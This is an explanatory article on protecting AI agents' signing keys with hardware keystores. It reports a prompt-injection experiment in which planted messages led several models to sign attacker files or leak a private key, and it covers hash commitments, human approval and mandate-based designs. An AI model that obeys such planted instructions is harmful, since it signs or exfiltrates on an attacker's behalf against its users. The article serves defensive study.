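In August 2026, Sambrook and Sovio published an experiment in which an AI agent could request signatures from a hardware keystore, their general term for TPMs, smart cards and similar devices. The agent had tools for reading files, fetching web pages, listing keys and signing. Its signing requests went to the keystore through PKCS#11.

Three language models took part: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each had a normal task, such as reading a contract and signing it. The researchers planted a message that claimed to come from the user and asked for one of four other things:

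- sign a different file, supposedly containing leaked budget data
- sign an altered version of the contract
- sign an extra file before starting the normal task
- read a private key file and output its contents

Sambrook and Sovio combined three normal tasks with the four attack goals and ran each combination four times, giving 48 trials per model and 144 in all. They then repeated the trials with all their checks turned on. Both times, they told the models to follow every request, so that the results would depend on the checks rather than on a model's own caution.

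The trials without checks used two setups. For the three signing goals, the private key stayed in the keystore and the agent could ask for signatures freely. For the key theft goal, there was no keystore, and the agent had ordinary access to a folder containing a private key file. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Successful attacks without the checks | Signed a substitute file | Signed an extra file first | Leaked the key | Total |
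|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 4 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 48 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 11 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 48 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 1 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 48 |
| **All three** | 16 of 72 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 26 of 144 |

The overall success rate was 18.1%. With all the checks on, none of the 144 attacks succeeded (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.6%). These totals combine two questions that have different answers.

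Agents that could read the key file leaked it in 8 of 36 trials. Once the key was in the keystore, they leaked it in none, because there was no file to read. This result therefore does not depend on how well a model resists attack. Most of the testing used SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates a keystore but has no physical protection. Sambrook and Sovio confirmed that their system also worked with a real TPM, but they did not repeat the attacks on it.

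Agents signed the attacker's file in 18 of 108 trials (about 17%), even though the key was in the keystore. Storing the key in hardware did not prevent this because each request came from an agent that was allowed to sign.

The exact rates are a poor guide to other agents. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, followed the planted message in only 1 of 48 trials. Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the totals because its own refusals would have hidden the effect of the checks. An earlier run of gpt-oss-120b through a different hosting service gave a success rate of 21.7% instead of 14.6%.

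### The checks and the missing person

The system ran several checks before a request reached the keystore:

- The agent needed a valid session, which lasted 300 seconds and allowed at most 15 signatures.
- The operator, meaning the person or trusted program in charge of the agent, had to have permitted the tool.
- If the operator had registered a file's hash in advance, the file to be signed had to match it.
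- A second language model compared the request with the user's original instruction.
- A person had to approve if the agent had fetched web content, if the second model was unsure, or if the operator had not registered a hash.

In the main test, the operator had always registered the right hash, and the hash comparison blocked every attempt to sign something else. Any correct comparison would do this, so the result mainly shows that the software had no obvious gap. With the checks on, the agents also completed all ten of the harmless tasks they attempted.

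The second model can miss a malicious request when an attacker influences the details it evaluates, so Sambrook and Sovio do not rely on it for any guarantee.

A different test covered work where the operator could not register a hash, such as processing an inbox and signing whatever needs a signature. The attack used altered descriptions of the agent's tools. Without checks, gpt-oss-120b signed the attacker's file in 26 of 30 trials and DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed it in all 30. When the system had to ask a person first, neither model got a signature for the attacker's file.

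But no person took part in the test. The attacks' requests for approval went unanswered until they timed out, and Sambrook and Sovio counted each timeout as a block. In the matching harmless task, the test program approved the request automatically, without checking it. A real operator would receive both kinds of request and have to tell them apart, which the signers at Bybit failed to do.

Frequent requests would make it harder for the person to know what is being signed. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts begin to accept them without reading. Their prototype does not limit how many prompts it sends.

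### Committing to the content in advance

The hash comparison, which Sambrook and Sovio call a payload commitment, avoids the need to judge a request when it arrives. Suppose the developer has reviewed a patch and wants the agent to apply it unchanged:

1. Before the agent starts, the developer or a trusted program computes the SHA-256 hash of the approved content.
2. The developer registers the hash through a command that the agent cannot see or call.
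3. The agent starts work and reads files, web pages and messages, any of which might contain planted instructions.
4. When the agent asks for a signature, the system hashes the content it has supplied.
5. If the two hashes match, the keystore signs without a prompt. If they differ, the system refuses.

The order matters because the developer decides before planted text can affect the agent's work. The system then checks only the content, not the agent's explanation. Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same approach for payments, where a person could set the amount and recipient before an agent reads an invoice.

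Registering a hash in advance does not work when nobody knows the result yet. If the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, the fix doesn't exist yet, so there is no hash to register. A person then has to decide, once again, whether to approve unfamiliar content.

A developer can often get around this by splitting the job. The agent writes the fix without permission to sign, the developer reviews it and registers its hash, and a new session commits exactly that version. The developer still has to review every line, but can be sure that nobody swaps the content afterwards. A package release needs more care, because a developer who reviews the source code but registers the hash of the finished package also approves anything malicious that the build step added.

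A real git commit includes the time and the identifier of the previous commit, which the developer may not know when registering the hash. The prototype therefore signs only a summary of the files and the commit message, and git can't yet verify the result.

The agent must also have no other way to use the key. If ordinary git commands on the same machine can use it, the agent can run `git commit` and get a signature without any of the checks. Sambrook and Sovio recommend separate keys for the agent and for people.

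The checks take little time, but the hardware can be slow. Without the second model, a signature took about 10 milliseconds with SoftHSMv2 and 350 with the TPM. When 20 agents shared the TPM, 67 of 100 signing requests failed, mostly because the agents' sessions expired while they waited.

### Mandates for routine work, approval for the rest

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, lets an agent do routine work under standing permission and asks a person about each high-risk action. A background program, separate from the agent, holds the agent's keys in hardware and decides whether to sign. It would work as follows:

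1. The program creates a key for one agent to use with one service. It shows the person a draft mandate in plain language. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
2. The person signs the mandate with a passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge. The service stores the mandate with the agent's public key.
3. For a routine action, the program checks the mandate and signs a record. The record contains the action, the service's address and challenge, the mandate's hash, a counter and a flag that marks the action as within the mandate.
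4. For a high-risk action, the program first sends a summary to the person's phone or computer. If the person agrees, their passkey signs the hash of the record, and a second flag marks the action as approved by a human.
5. The service checks the signatures, the flags and the mandate. It then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key, using DPoP.

The harness that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the language model cannot influence it. A browser supplies the origin in much the same way during a passkey login.

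In the release example, a mandate could let the agent push to one repository for a week and require fresh approval for every upload to the registry. The developer would see few prompts, all for important actions. Binding each approval to the record's hash would also prevent its reuse for another upload.

The protection would depend on how the registry described an action. If the description were only "publish version 2.0", an attacker could still change the package before the upload, so the description would also have to include the package's hash. The registry would also have to limit the token to the approved upload. Otherwise one approval could cover everything the agent did until the token expired.

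Ganesan expects the design to have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm, partly because a person would have had to approve each publication. This assumes that the person would have refused, which is reasonable if the prompt was unexpected. But the attack on TanStack began during a genuine release, when a maintainer might have been expecting a prompt. Eighty-four requests would have looked suspicious, but the maintainer might have approved a single request for a malicious version, mistaking it for the genuine release.

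The Agent Authenticator is an unimplemented design. Ganesan reports no measurements and says user studies would be needed to find out whether people read such prompts carefully.

### Presence without a person

The July draft of *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) also proposes keeping an agent's key in hardware, but it uses "presence" differently, to mean that all the conditions for using the key currently hold. A condition might be that the computer started with approved software, that its security settings are correct or that a permission is still in force. If a condition fails, the key stops working at the next attempt to use it.

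Ganesan says the draft makes keys usable only while a verified user is present at the device. The draft's own definition is broader and does not require a person to do anything when the key signs. On a healthy laptop where the conditions for using the key are met, a hijacked agent could therefore get a malicious request signed as easily as a normal one, unless something else limited the agent.

| | Agent Authenticator | Condition-bounded credentials |
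|---|---|---|
| **Before a routine signature** | The action must be within a mandate that a person signed | The device's conditions must hold |
| **Before a high-risk signature** | A person must also approve that action | The same conditions must hold |
| **If someone copies the agent's files** | The key stays in the hardware | The key stays in the hardware |
| **Status** | A design with no implementation | An individual draft from a vendor |

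Nguyen-Huu and colleagues write that their method does not establish whether a person authorized an action or whether the action is allowed, and that other mechanisms must establish both. A service could combine the draft's device checks with a person's signed approval of the same action.

The draft comes from WinMagic, a security company, and the IETF has not adopted it. But it does address agents that work on the same device as their user, where the key can also depend on the user's verified presence. It allows permission in advance for an agent that keeps working while the user is away. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues call this a deliberate exception and advise keeping it short and narrow, because the permission is more like a token while it lasts.
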